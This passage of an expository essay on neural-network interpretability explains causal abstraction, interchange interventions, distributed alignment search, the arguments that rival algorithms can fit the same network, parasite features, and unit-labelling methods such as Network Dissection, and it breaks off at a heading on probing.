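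- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)
- g₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), g₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂), g₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂), g₄ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄)
- y = ReLU(g₁ + g₂ − 0.99g₃ − 0.99g₄)

The output means "yes" if y is 0 and "no" if y is positive. The alignment matches each input xᵢ to Aᵢ, the neurons h₁ and h₂ jointly to B₁, h₃ and h₄ jointly to B₂, and y to C. B₁ is 1 ("same") if h₁ = h₂ and 0 ("different") if not, and B₂ works the same way with h₃ and h₄. The four g neurons have no counterpart in the circuit.

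On the input (1, 0, 1, 1), the network computes:

1. In the first hidden layer, h₁ = max(0, 1 − 0) = 1 and h₂ = max(0, 0 − 1) = 0. Since x₃ = x₄, both h₃ and h₄ are 0. The layer's values are (1, 0, 0, 0).
2. In the second hidden layer, g₁ = 1, g₂ = max(0, −1) = 0, g₃ = 1 and g₄ = 0. The layer's values are (1, 0, 1, 0).
3. The output is y = 1 + 0 − 0.99 − 0 = 0.01, which means "no".

These values translate to B₁ = 0 because h₁ and h₂ differ, B₂ = 1 because h₃ and h₄ are equal, and C = 0. The circuit gave the same values.

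To test the account, we need to change values inside the network. An interchange intervention runs the network on one input, the base, but replaces some internal values with those from a run on another input, the source. Suppose the base is (1, 0, 1, 1), the source is (1, 1, 0, 1), and we copy h₁ and h₂ from the source run. Both are 0 there because the source's first two inputs match. The first hidden layer is now (0, 0, 0, 0), every g neuron is 0, and y is 0, so the output changes to "yes".

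The circuit predicts this. B₁ is 1 on the source and B₂ is 1 on the base, so setting B₁ to 1 on the base makes C equal to 1. "Yes" is the wrong answer for the base input, but the network should give it if h₁ and h₂ carry "same or different" and an experimenter has overwritten "different" with "same".

### What the pair carries and what one neuron carries

The neuron h₁ is active exactly when input 1 is on and input 2 is off. Someone labelling it from its activation record would write "input 1 on, input 2 off", and this label would be right on all sixteen possible inputs. The semantic account assigns "same or different" to h₁ and h₂ jointly and nothing to h₁ alone, and it doesn't use the label anywhere.

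The table shows three interchange interventions on the base (1, 0, 1, 1), including the one above. The last column gives the answer we would expect if the copied neurons carry "same or different" for the first pair.

| Neurons copied | Source | First hidden layer afterwards | y | Network's answer | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ and h₂ | (1, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | yes | yes |
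| h₁ and h₂ | (0, 1, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0.01 | no | no |
| h₁ only | (0, 1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | yes | no |

When the source is (0, 1, 1, 1), its first two inputs differ, as they do in the base, but in the opposite order. Copying both neurons leaves the answer at "no", which is consistent with the pair carrying whether the inputs differ but not the direction of the difference. Copying h₁ alone changes the answer to "yes", so h₁ does not carry "same or different" by itself. We can also see this without an intervention, because h₁ is 0 both when the first two inputs match (0, 0) and when they differ (0, 1), so no map from the value of h₁ could give the right value of B₁ in both cases.

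But "input 1 on, input 2 off" is not a good description of what h₁ contributes either. Every g neuron gives h₁ and h₂ the same weight, so the later layers respond only to their sum. The first hidden layer encodes which of the two inputs was on, but the rest of the network doesn't use that information.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues discuss a similar case from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A bird that has been trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. Saying the crimson colour caused the peck is misleading, because it suggests the bird would have ignored a scarlet target. Similarly, "input 1 on, input 2 off" suggests the network would have behaved differently if input 1 had been off and input 2 on.

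The best claim about the meaning of h₁ alone may be that its activity signifies that the first two inputs differ. This fits both what activates h₁ and what its activity causes. But it is only half of what we'd like to know, because an inactive h₁ doesn't signify that the inputs match.

### Hidden values without a meaning

The rule "equal means same" gives a meaning to every pair of values for h₁ and h₂, including pairs that never occur. On the input (0, 1, 1, 1), the first hidden layer is (0, 1, 0, 0). If an experimenter forces h₁ to 1, the layer becomes (1, 1, 0, 0). No input produces these values, because h₁ is positive only if x₁ > x₂, and h₂ is positive only if x₂ > x₁.

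Now h₁ = h₂, so the rule translates the first pair as "same". The second pair is also "same", and the circuit predicts "yes". But the network computes g = (2, 0, 2, 0) and y = 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, which means "no".

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues avoid this kind of failure by leaving π undefined for values that no input produces. An earlier definition by Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern did not allow such gaps. With the gaps, the assignment for h₁ and h₂ is:

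- (0, 0) means "same".
- (1, 0) and (0, 1) mean "different".
- Every other pair of values has no meaning.

The circuit is an abstraction of the network under this partial assignment, but not under the unrestricted rule.

Changing the rule to "both zero means same, and anything else means different" fails for extreme values, although it gives the right answer for (1, 1, 0, 0) and agrees with "equal means same" on every value that an input can produce. If an experimenter sets the first hidden layer to (5, 0, 0.01, 0), both pairs count as "different", so the prediction is "yes". But the network computes y = 4.99 − 0.99 × 5.01, which is about 0.03, so the output is "no".

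These gaps matter when someone experiments on one neuron at a time. Copying h₁ alone from the source (1, 0, 1, 1) to the base (0, 1, 1, 1) also produces (1, 1, 0, 0). Copying h₁ and h₂ together always gives them a pair of values that has a meaning, because both values come from the same real run. An odd result from the single-neuron experiment is therefore not evidence against the semantic account, which makes no prediction for that case. But the account does leave some of the network's possible behaviour unexplained.

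### Scoring an imperfect match

Trained networks rarely satisfy the condition exactly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions whose output matches the circuit's prediction. The hand-built network has sixteen possible inputs, so there are 256 pairs of base and source. Copying h₁ and h₂ to test B₁ produces the predicted output for all 256, for an IIA of 1. If the base and source are always the same input, the intervention changes nothing and IIA equals ordinary task accuracy.

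A middling IIA is hard to interpret. Suppose we wrongly align B₁ with h₁ alone and repeat the 256 tests. The result matches the prediction in 176 of them, an IIA of 0.69, although h₁ doesn't carry "same or different". Someone who saw only the score might think the assignment needed only a small correction.

Li and colleagues studied a case like this by fine-tuning GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to compute "(p and q) or r", which it did with 99.7% accuracy. They then searched for a place in the model that carried the final answer. One candidate, in layer 7, had an IIA of about 0.78.

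To find out where this candidate failed, they linked two inputs only if copying the candidate's value from one to the other gave the predicted result in both directions. They found two groups of inputs in which at least 98% of the pairs were linked, one where "p and q" was false and one where it was true. Copying values worked within each group but often failed between them.

This is what we would expect if the candidate carried only r. When "p and q" is false, the answer equals r, and when it is true, the answer is "true" whatever r is. If p, q and r are independent and each is true half the time, a unit that carried only r would have an IIA of 13/16, or about 0.81, when tested as a carrier of the final answer. This is close to the reported score. The claim that the candidate represents the final answer was therefore probably false, even though it passed more than three quarters of the tests.

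Li and colleagues then added "p and q" to the high-level model as a separate variable and repeated the procedure, which identified p as the next missing variable. They eventually recovered the full structure. So an imperfect IIA can help improve an account if someone looks at which interventions fail.

### How the middle elements get their meanings

So far, "same" has meant only that two numbers are equal. Geiger, Harding and Icard suppose that x₁ and x₂ represent two shapes, x₃ and x₄ represent the expressions on two faces, and the output represents "yes" or "no". They argue that h₃ and h₄ then jointly represent whether the two faces have the same expression.

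B₂ gets this content from its causal role in the circuit. B₂ depends only on the two faces, is 1 exactly when their expressions match, and must be right for the final answer to be reliable. Geiger, Harding and Icard find that it meets Harding's three conditions of information, use and possible misrepresentation. For example, if both faces are smiling and someone sets B₂ to 0, B₂ misrepresents them as having different expressions, which makes the answer wrong. The abstraction shows that the neurons h₃ and h₄ play the same role in the network, so they inherit B₂'s content.

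The role of B₂ determines the relation, but the things related depend on what the inputs represent. If x₃ and x₄ represented arrows that point up or down, then h₃ and h₄ would represent whether the arrows point the same way, even though all the weights, activations and intervention results would be unchanged.

The argument therefore assumes that the inputs and outputs already have meanings, and Geiger, Harding and Icard set aside the question of where those meanings come from. This may be harmless for a network that receives shapes from an experimenter, but for a language model it leaves open the earlier question of whether a unit is about horses or about the word "horse".

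It also assumes that causal role is enough to give the middle elements their content. This is the functional role theory, which supporters of teleosemantics would not accept without some fact about the network's training.

A more difficult assumption concerns error. Suppose a trained network matches the circuit except that it treats one pair of different shapes as the same, and so gives a wrong answer. We would naturally say that the network misrepresents the two shapes, but we could also write a second circuit with this exception built into the rule for B₁. The second circuit would match the network perfectly, and by its standard the network's internal state would contain no mistake. This is the disjunction problem again, applied to whole algorithms instead of single units.

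Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that, strictly speaking, the network implements the circuit with the exception. We can say the network made a mistake only if we have another reason to prefer the less accurate circuit. That circuit might be simpler and so more useful for prediction, or a larger system might treat the wrong answer as an error and tend to correct it. Causal abstraction provides a precise test of whether an account fits the network, but it supplies neither of these reasons and so can't determine when the network is wrong.

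The choice of inputs also affects how broad a meaning the middle elements have. Suppose a child does well at the task with shapes and faces and also knows up from down. If the child compares relations the way the circuit does, replacing the faces with arrows should make no difference. If the child fails with arrows, the state corresponding to B₂ represents at best sameness of faces, not sameness in general. The same applies to a network tested on only a narrow set of inputs.

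### Why trained networks usually need a rotation

The hand-built network has separate neurons for each pair of inputs because someone designed it that way. Training doesn't usually produce such a tidy arrangement. In the two-neuron network that computes "x₁ and x₂", for example, each neuron mixes both inputs, and the meanings appear only after a rotation of 20 degrees.

If no nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, one can rotate a layer's activations and change the next layer's weights to undo the rotation without changing any output. A function such as ReLU removes this freedom, but networks with ReLU often spread information over shared neurons anyway. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe this sharing as one of the main lessons of neural network research in the 1980s.

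An alignment that gives each variable its own set of neurons will then fail, even if the network does compute the variables. The remedy is to transform the activations into new coordinates before looking for a match. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) calls the function that does this an alignment map. It must be one-to-one, so that it loses no information and can be reversed. *Parasite Features* (2026) likewise defines it as a learned function φ that turns a layer's d activations into d new coordinates. An experimenter applies φ to the base and source activations, copies some of the new coordinates from source to base, applies the inverse of φ, and runs the rest of the network.

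Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in the paper with the two-neuron network, restricts φ to rotations and similar length-preserving changes of axes, and learns one by gradient descent. For a single variable of the circuit, it works as follows:

1. Choose a layer of the network and a number k of new coordinates for the variable.
2. For a base b and a source s, calculate from the circuit what the output should be if the variable takes its source value.
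3. Rotate both sets of activations, copy the k coordinates and rotate back. If R is the rotation matrix and M is a matrix that keeps the k coordinates and sets the rest to zero, the new activations are h′ = Rᵀ[(I − M)R h(b) + M R h(s)].
4. Run the rest of the network on h′ and adjust R to bring the output closer to the circuit's prediction. The network's own weights do not change.

After repeating this over many pairs of base and source inputs, the experimenter measures interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) with the learned rotation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the result as a set of subspaces, one for each variable, plus an extra subspace for activity that doesn't affect the behaviour in question. The extra subspace gets no meaning, so this kind of account is partial as well.

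The search doesn't directly identify what each neural value means. *PLOT* (2026) makes this point by calling its result an "intervention handle", which specifies where and how to change the network but doesn't translate neural values into values of the circuit's variables. Getting a translation requires taking inputs for which the circuit's values are known and seeing which neural values they produce.

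Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a network with three hidden layers that they had trained on hierarchical equality, using a random vector to represent each object. The network solved the task perfectly. When they aligned B₁ and B₂ with groups of whole neurons in the first layer, the best IIA was 0.73. With a learned rotation, IIA reached 1.00 in a layer of 16 neurons, measured on the examples used to learn the rotation.

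That result supports a semantic account of the network without giving a meaning to any one unit. The perfect score required eight directions for each of the two relations. With one direction for each, IIA was 0.88, so the claim that a single direction means "the first pair matches" would be a good approximation at best.

Geiger and colleagues also tried a high-level model whose only intermediate variable was the identity of the first object, and IIA stayed near 0.5, which is chance. They then applied DAS to networks with random weights that could not do the task. The search could not raise IIA above chance when the hidden layer was small, but it could when the layer was far larger than the input, because there was more random structure to search through. A high IIA is therefore better evidence when the search had few options. Sutter and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that any algorithm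 can be matched to any network if there is no limit on the alignment map.

Even a subspace with a perfect IIA can have finer structure within it. Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to a BERT model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another. The two sentences differed in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace that seemed to represent whether the first word entails the second, with an IIA of 1.00. But a second rotation within this subspace separated it into one part for each word's identity, with an IIA of up to 0.98.

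Geiger and colleagues concluded that the subspace was a data structure holding two words, not a representation of the relation between them. When they ran the same test on the hierarchical equality network, IIA was only about 0.5, so that network does seem to represent the relation and not just the two objects. In the BERT experiment, the claim that the subspace carries the entailment relation would have passed every interchange intervention and still been misleading about what the subspace represents.

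Later work applies the method to much larger models. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) studied the language model Alpaca with a version called Boundless DAS, which learns how many coordinates each variable needs, so the experimenter does not have to try different values of k. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses DAS to help explain how the language model Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, and traces this reasoning to ordinary base-10 addition.

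A rotation is a modest change, since each new coordinate is still a weighted sum of neurons. Other alignment maps stretch the idea of a vehicle much further. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a second circuit with two intermediate variables. D₁ is 1 if A₁ = A₂, and D₂ is the final answer. C copies D₂, so D₁ has no effect on the output. Yet if we define B₁ as D₁, and B₂ as 1 when D₁ = D₂ and 0 otherwise, we get the original circuit back exactly.

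To set B₁ to 1 in this circuit, we have to set D₁ to 1 and also replace the rule for D₂ with one that compares only A₃ and A₄. No state of the circuit plays the role of B₁, and the vehicle, if there is one, is an operation that rewrites part of the computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that this circuit implements the original in a minimal sense, because the translated interventions have all the predicted effects. They doubt that the original would explain how someone using the circuit's method solved the task, or predict what would happen with new inputs.

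## Proofs and experiments: how rival accounts can fit the same network

Unrestricted alignment maps raise a new version of a problem that philosophers faced decades ago, when they asked what makes a physical object a computer.

### The triviality arguments

Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that almost every physical system implements every finite computation. Shagrir explains in *Computation, implementation, cognition* that this worried philosophers of mind because, if running the right computation is enough for having a mind, almost every physical system would have one.

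The argument is against a simple view of implementation, which *Computation in Context* (2024) sets out. On this view, a physical system implements a machine if some map f from physical states to machine states preserves the transitions. This means that if the machine goes from m₁ to m₂, any physical state that f maps to m₁ must lead to a state that f maps to m₂.

Suppose a rock cools through four slightly different physical states, s₁ to s₄, and a machine alternates between two states, A and B. If we map s₁ and s₃ to A, and s₂ and s₄ to B, the rock goes through A, B, A, B, so it implements the machine. The same trick works for any machine and any object that never repeats a state, because nothing limits which physical states we may group together. Searle's *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* uses the example of a wall that runs the word processor WordStar.

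Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that Putnam's argument fails because the map covers only what the rock happened to do. To implement an automaton, a system must also be such that it would have behaved as the automaton does from other states and with other inputs. Chalmers also divides the machine's state into components. Each component must correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and the parts must affect one another as the components do. To implement the hierarchical equality circuit, a rock would need separate parts for B₁ and B₂, and changing the B₁ part would have to change the answer in the right cases.

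In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop argued against Chalmers for the weaker claim that, over a limited time, every open system implements a single run of a machine on a single input. This may matter for theories of consciousness, which were Bishop's target, but a semantic account of a network covers many inputs. *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered* lists twelve defenders of computational theories of mind, including Chalmers, and notes that they generally added constraints, as he did.

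Sutter and colleagues proved that the constraints of causal abstraction are not enough, even though they seem to be the right ones, since interventions test what a network would have done.

### A match for every algorithm

Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if there are infinitely many. This is true of texts and of digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
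- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm for the task is an abstraction of the network under some alignment map, with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). The last assumption rules out pairing a network with an algorithm for a different task, such as a network that recognises cats with a chess program. But if a hundred algorithms give the same outputs as the network, the theorem applies to all of them.

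The hierarchical equality circuit and a rival show how the proof works. The original checks whether input 1 equals input 2 and whether input 3 equals input 4, then checks whether the two results are equal. The rival does the same but pairs input 1 with input 3 and input 2 with input 4. When each input is 0 or 1, both circuits output "yes" exactly when an even number of inputs are 1, so testing their outputs cannot distinguish them.

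Take a network that solves the task and has a hidden layer of three neurons, with different activations for each of the sixteen inputs. (The hand-built network does not qualify, because its first hidden layer is all zeros for both (0, 0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 1).) We can build an alignment map φ for the original circuit as follows:

1. Number the inputs by reading them in binary, so that (1, 0, 1, 1) is 11 and (1, 1, 1, 1) is 15.
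2. Let φ put this number in all three new coordinates. The activations for input 11 become (11, 11, 11). The first coordinate carries B₁, the second carries B₂, and the third is spare. A table gives the values: B₁ is "different" for 11 and "same" for 15.
3. Copy the first coordinate from input 15 to input 11. The result is (15, 11, 11), which no input produces, so φ does not yet connect it with any activations.
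4. B₁ is now "same". B₂ is also "same", because inputs 3 and 4 match in input 11. The circuit's answer is therefore "yes". Pick any unused activations that make the network answer "yes", and let φ connect them with (15, 11, 11). Do the same for every other combination.

For the rival circuit, we change only the table and the choices at step 4. Its first variable is "same" for input 15, because inputs 1 and 3 match. Its second is "different" for input 11, because inputs 2 and 4 do not match. The rival's answer is "no", so we connect (15, 11, 11) with activations that make the network answer "no". Each circuit then has perfect IIA under its own map.

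Sutter and colleagues do this layer by layer for networks and algorithms in general. There are always enough activations to choose from, because there are only countably many combinations but uncountably many settings that lead to each answer.

Both maps are right about what the network does with any given activations. They differ in which activations they count as "B₁ from one input and B₂ from another", and the definition of causal abstraction allows either choice. The circuit's structure comes from the table. The network only has to have different activations for different inputs and produce each answer under some intervention.

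Requiring each variable to have its own place does not help. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where a variable is represented, and that an alignment is needed to specify this. But φ already gives B₁ and B₂ separate coordinates, and it puts all the information about the input in both.

### Whether a search finds such maps

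A map that exists might still be impossible to learn, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn such maps in experiments. They started with a three-layer network that solved the hierarchical equality task more than 99% of the time. They compared three kinds of alignment map. The first leaves the neurons as they are, the second rotates the activations, and the third passes the activations through a second neural network that can also run backwards. The third kind can bend and stretch the activation space, and adding layers to the second network makes the map more powerful.

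With non-linear maps, IIA for the two algorithms that compute equalities was close to perfect in every layer. With rotations, it fell substantially in the third layer, as in the original DAS experiments, and that result alone might suggest that the network no longer represents the equalities there in a usable form. On networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about the task, the most powerful map still gave an IIA above 80%.

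The search did not find everything that the theorem allows. For an algorithm that stores the identity of the first object, IIA stayed near 50% under all three kinds of map. Further tests indicated that the activations contained the object's identity, but that the map was too weak to use it.

In the second task, indirect object identification, a model given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Sutter and colleagues looked for this variable in models with 31 million to 410 million parameters from Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from different stages of training.

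Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet with a non-linear map, IIA reached 100% in randomly initialised models of every size. The 410-million-parameter model began to do the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave near-perfect IIA at every stage of training. Maps of one or two layers gave perfect IIA only as training went on. Rotations came close to perfect IIA only in the fully trained model, and their IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy.

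A random model can't name the recipient, so in these cases the answer must come from the alignment map. An easy way to show this would be to use the same sentence as base and source, because the random model then fails as usual. But this check only works on networks that can't do the task, and researchers mostly study ones that can.

### Counting the accounts of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found many rival accounts that fit the same network, without transforming its activations. They trained networks small enough to check the candidate accounts one by one. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It computes exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one input is true.

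They first searched for every part of the network that could compute XOR alone, testing each one by deleting the rest of the network and running what was left on the validation data. They found 85 parts that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each neuron in these parts as a logic gate, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per part, or 45,543 in total.

One neuron can have several readings. Suppose a neuron adds its two binary inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. With a threshold of 0.5 it means "at least one input is on", and with a threshold of 1.5 it means "both inputs are on". Either label can be part of a consistent account if the labels on later neurons fit it.

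Next, Méloux and colleagues started from algorithms for XOR, which can be built from simpler gates in many ways, such as "p or q, but not both" and "p without q, or q without p". They listed 56 formulas, picked two, and searched for groups of neurons that could carry the intermediate values. They found 159 mappings with perfect IIA, including some for each formula.

The 159 mappings are the more troubling result because they passed the interventions too, and they include two different algorithms for the same network. The 45,543 readings only had to fit activations on ordinary inputs, and many of the 85 parts may overlap or back one another up without conflicting. Some of the ambiguity also comes from allowing only two values per neuron, since "the number of inputs that are on" would describe the adding neuron better than either label.

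When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one reading. Preferring the smallest account did not narrow the candidates to one.

Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of rival accounts, up to about four gates. This gives some hope for large models, which use each neuron for many tasks. But a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to language models, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear there should explain why.

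### Allowing only linear maps

The obvious response to Sutter and colleagues is to forbid complicated maps. A rotation cannot store an algorithm in a table, and Sutter and colleagues agree that their theorem does not apply to linear maps. Geiger, Harding and Icard also support the restriction on the grounds that later parts of a system can probably read linearly decodable information easily. They know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly.

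Smaller networks sometimes use other formats. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention recurrent networks, trained to repeat a sequence of symbols, that use a vector's direction to store a symbol's identity and the vector's length to store the symbol's position in the sequence. A search limited to linear maps could miss a true account of such a network.

*Parasite Features* showed in November 2026 that linear maps can also find things that are not there. Suppose a hypothetical language model has two directions, g and n. Activity along g is −1 after a masculine subject and 1 after a feminine one. Activity along n makes the next verb singular if it is negative and plural if it is positive. After "The man next to the counter", (g, n) is (−1, −1), and after "The woman next to the counter", it is (1, −1). The model correctly predicts "is" both times.

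We now choose the new coordinates u = g and v = n − g. The sentence about the man becomes (−1, 0), and the sentence about the woman becomes (1, −2). Copying u from the second to the first gives (1, 0), which translates back to g = 1 and n = 1, so the model predicts "are". This happens because v mixes n with g, so holding v fixed while g changes forces n to change as well. The map therefore makes the model appear to use a subject's gender to choose the number of the verb.

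*Parasite Features* defines a parasite feature as a combination of one direction that separates the inputs and another, causally unrelated direction that steers the output. It proves that a suitable linear map exists whenever there are two such directions and the groups of inputs are far enough apart relative to the spread within each group. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

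The experiments used a rotation followed by a linear change to only two coordinates. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, this was enough to make the subject's gender control the verb's number on sentences not used in the search. Nobody would believe this account of the model, so it does little harm.

The second case could easily have misled someone. In a benchmark for interpretability methods, one hypothesis was that a model adding 27 and 64 uses an intermediate variable for carrying the one. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of such sums right. Rotations had failed to find the variable, but the slightly freer map found something that behaved like it. Setting it to "no carry" should change the answer from 91 to 81, and interventions of this kind usually had the predicted effect.

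Deleting the two dimensions that the map had found lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs left it at 99.1%. This is strong evidence that the model hardly needed those two dimensions for addition, but not proof, because language models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part. More tellingly, a map could use the same separation between inputs to change the sum by amounts other than ten, which makes no sense if the original map had found the carry.

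Tighter restrictions on alignment maps help a little. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* allows only linear maps that never lengthen a vector. If an alignment map and its inverse both had to obey this rule, only rotations and reflections would be allowed. That would exclude the map in the gender example, but not parasites that need only a rotation.

### Charging for complexity

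One could penalize complicated maps for their complexity instead of banning them. In the sixteen-input example, the map needs 240 entries for interventions on B₁ alone, one for each ordered pair of different inputs, so it explains little. A rotation of three coordinates takes only three numbers.

It is hard to decide how much complexity is too much. Sutter and colleagues compare this problem to an older debate about probes, in which a powerful classifier may compute a property that the network itself never computed. Researchers proposed penalising long descriptions, controlling for memorisation and reporting accuracy at every level of complexity, but they never agreed on an answer. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to trust rotations on the Pythia models because their IIA follows the models' accuracy, though they admit they can't justify this formally. The rotations also sometimes scored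 higher than the model did on the task, which suggests that even rotations had learned some of the task themselves.

An untrained copy of the network provides a rough baseline. With an eight-layer map, the trained and untrained Pythia models both reach near-perfect IIA, so we can't use the score to learn what training taught the model. With a rotation, the trained model does much better, which must be due to training. The comparison is less useful against parasites, because training may create both of the directions that a parasite joins.

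### Asking the account to generalise and predict

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it, and they point out that such a map would give a researcher real control over the network. But they argue that not every implementation is explanatory. We see only a small sample of what a network does, and we usually want to predict how it will handle new inputs or behave after more training. In their view, an account is explanatory if it helps with these predictions.

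The table in the sixteen-input example cannot handle a seventeenth input, because it has no entry for it. The learned maps did better, since Sutter and colleagues measured IIA on inputs they had kept out of the search. But the map for indirect object identification failed when the test sentences used names that never occurred in training. It had apparently learned something about particular names, whereas the algorithm is supposed to work for any two people.

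Geiger, Harding and Icard also cite some positive evidence for this approach. Huang and colleagues used linear maps to find causal variables in language models, then predicted how the models would do on altered versions of a task. For example, a model that can judge whether a price lies between two others should still be able to do so when the prices are in Turkish lira. The variables helped to predict performance on the altered tasks in cases where other methods could fail.

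However, testing on new inputs won't expose every false account. The gender map also worked on new sentences, because the model separates masculine from feminine subjects in those too. The model's ordinary behaviour refutes that account, since the model doesn't write "the woman are". The account of carrying is harder to refute, because it predicts the right sums. Deleting the supposed variable exposes its weakness, because the sums stay right.

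So it matters which predictions we test. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) compare the problem to distinguishing two iron filings, one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. The paper asks researchers to state which interventions they used and which explanations those interventions cannot distinguish.

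### Beyond fit

An account still has to fit the network, because one that wrongly predicts the results of interventions is wrong about something, or at best approximate. To show more than fit, its supporters have to test whether the same search would also support something false. They can run it on an untrained network, on a nonsensical rule such as the one about gender and verbs, and on rival algorithms with the same outputs. If these all score well, the favoured account's own score is not evidence for it.

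The variable should also matter when nobody is intervening. *Parasite Features* offers a way to check this by comparing where sentences lie in activation space before and after an intervention. When the same method found a genuine variable, the subject's number in ordinary subject-verb agreement, sentences with singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. The intervention moved a sentence to the region where sentences of the other kind normally lie. In the gender example, both sentences start with n = −1, and the intervention moves one of them to a region where neither normally lies. Méloux and colleagues also recommend that an account give a causal justification for leaving out any parts it assigns no meaning.

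More than one account may pass all these tests. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to control a network can pick whichever account is more convenient, but someone who wants to say what its parts mean should claim only what the surviving accounts agree on. For the neuron that adds its inputs, "at least one is on" and "both are on" agree that more activity means more inputs on, so that claim is safe to make.

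## Observation: which inputs activate a unit

Causal abstraction tests a hypothesis about a whole computation. Most published labels for single units are based on something simpler, a record of which inputs activate the unit. Labeling methods differ in where the inputs come from and how they turn the record into a description.

### Strongest activations and synthesised inputs

The simplest method needs only a unit and a large collection of inputs. A researcher runs the network on all of them, sorts them by the unit's activation, and looks at the top ten or twenty for something they have in common. The result is a short description, such as "photographs of dogs".

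The collection may not contain the input that would activate the unit most. Feucht and Bau describe an alternative that Dumitru Erhan proposed in 2009, which is to construct an input. Starting from an arbitrary image x, an optimiser repeatedly makes small changes that raise the unit's activation h(x), while keeping the image's overall magnitude ‖x‖ at a fixed value ρ. Without that limit, it could often raise the activation just by making the pixel values more extreme. The result approximates

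x* = argmax h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ.

In a network that recognized handwritten digits, this produced lines and curves for units in early layers and whole digits for units in late layers.

Text is less suitable than images for synthesising inputs, because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed slightly. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) mentions only two earlier attempts to synthesise inputs for language models. It drops a requirement from earlier work that the result consist of entries in the model's vocabulary, so the optimiser can produce inputs that don't correspond to any text.

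Both methods show what activates a unit most strongly, but not what its weaker activations have in common or how many similar inputs leave it inactive.

### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the researcher's impression with a measurement. Their method applies to image networks in which each unit produces a map, with one activation for each location in the image. It also needs a set of images in which people have marked the pixels that show each of more than a thousand concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours. For a unit k, it works as follows:

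1. Run the network on every image and record the unit's activation at every location.
2. Choose a threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of locations.
3. Scale each map up to the size of its image and mark the pixels above the threshold. Call this region M(x).
4. For each concept c, compare M(x) with L(x), the region that people marked as showing c.

The comparison uses intersection over union (IoU), with sums over the images:

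IoU = Σ|M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ|M(x) ∪ L(x)|.

Suppose the unit's regions cover 1,000 pixels in total, people marked 3,000 pixels as "lamp", and 800 pixels belong to both. The union has 3,200 pixels, so the IoU is 0.25. The unit's label is the concept with the highest IoU, if that IoU is above 0.04.

The IoU cut-off of 0.04 is low. If the unit's regions and the concept's regions have the same total area, they need to overlap by only 8% to meet it, so most of a "lamp detector's" strong activations could be on other things. Bau and colleagues mainly wanted to compare networks, and they found that the choice of cut-off did not change how the networks ranked. The choice matters much more for a claim about one unit.

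Raters also judged whether the labels fitted the image patches that most strongly activated each unit. In the last convolutional layer, among units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the method's labels and 91% of labels that people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because the list had too few colours and textures.

The method can only label a unit with a concept from its list. It labelled one unit "crosswalk" that a person had labelled "horizontal lines", and a high overlap with crosswalks would not show which label was better, since crosswalks consist of parallel lines. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) adds that only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit, and that a match does not show whether the unit plays the concept's role in the network's decisions.

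### Probing

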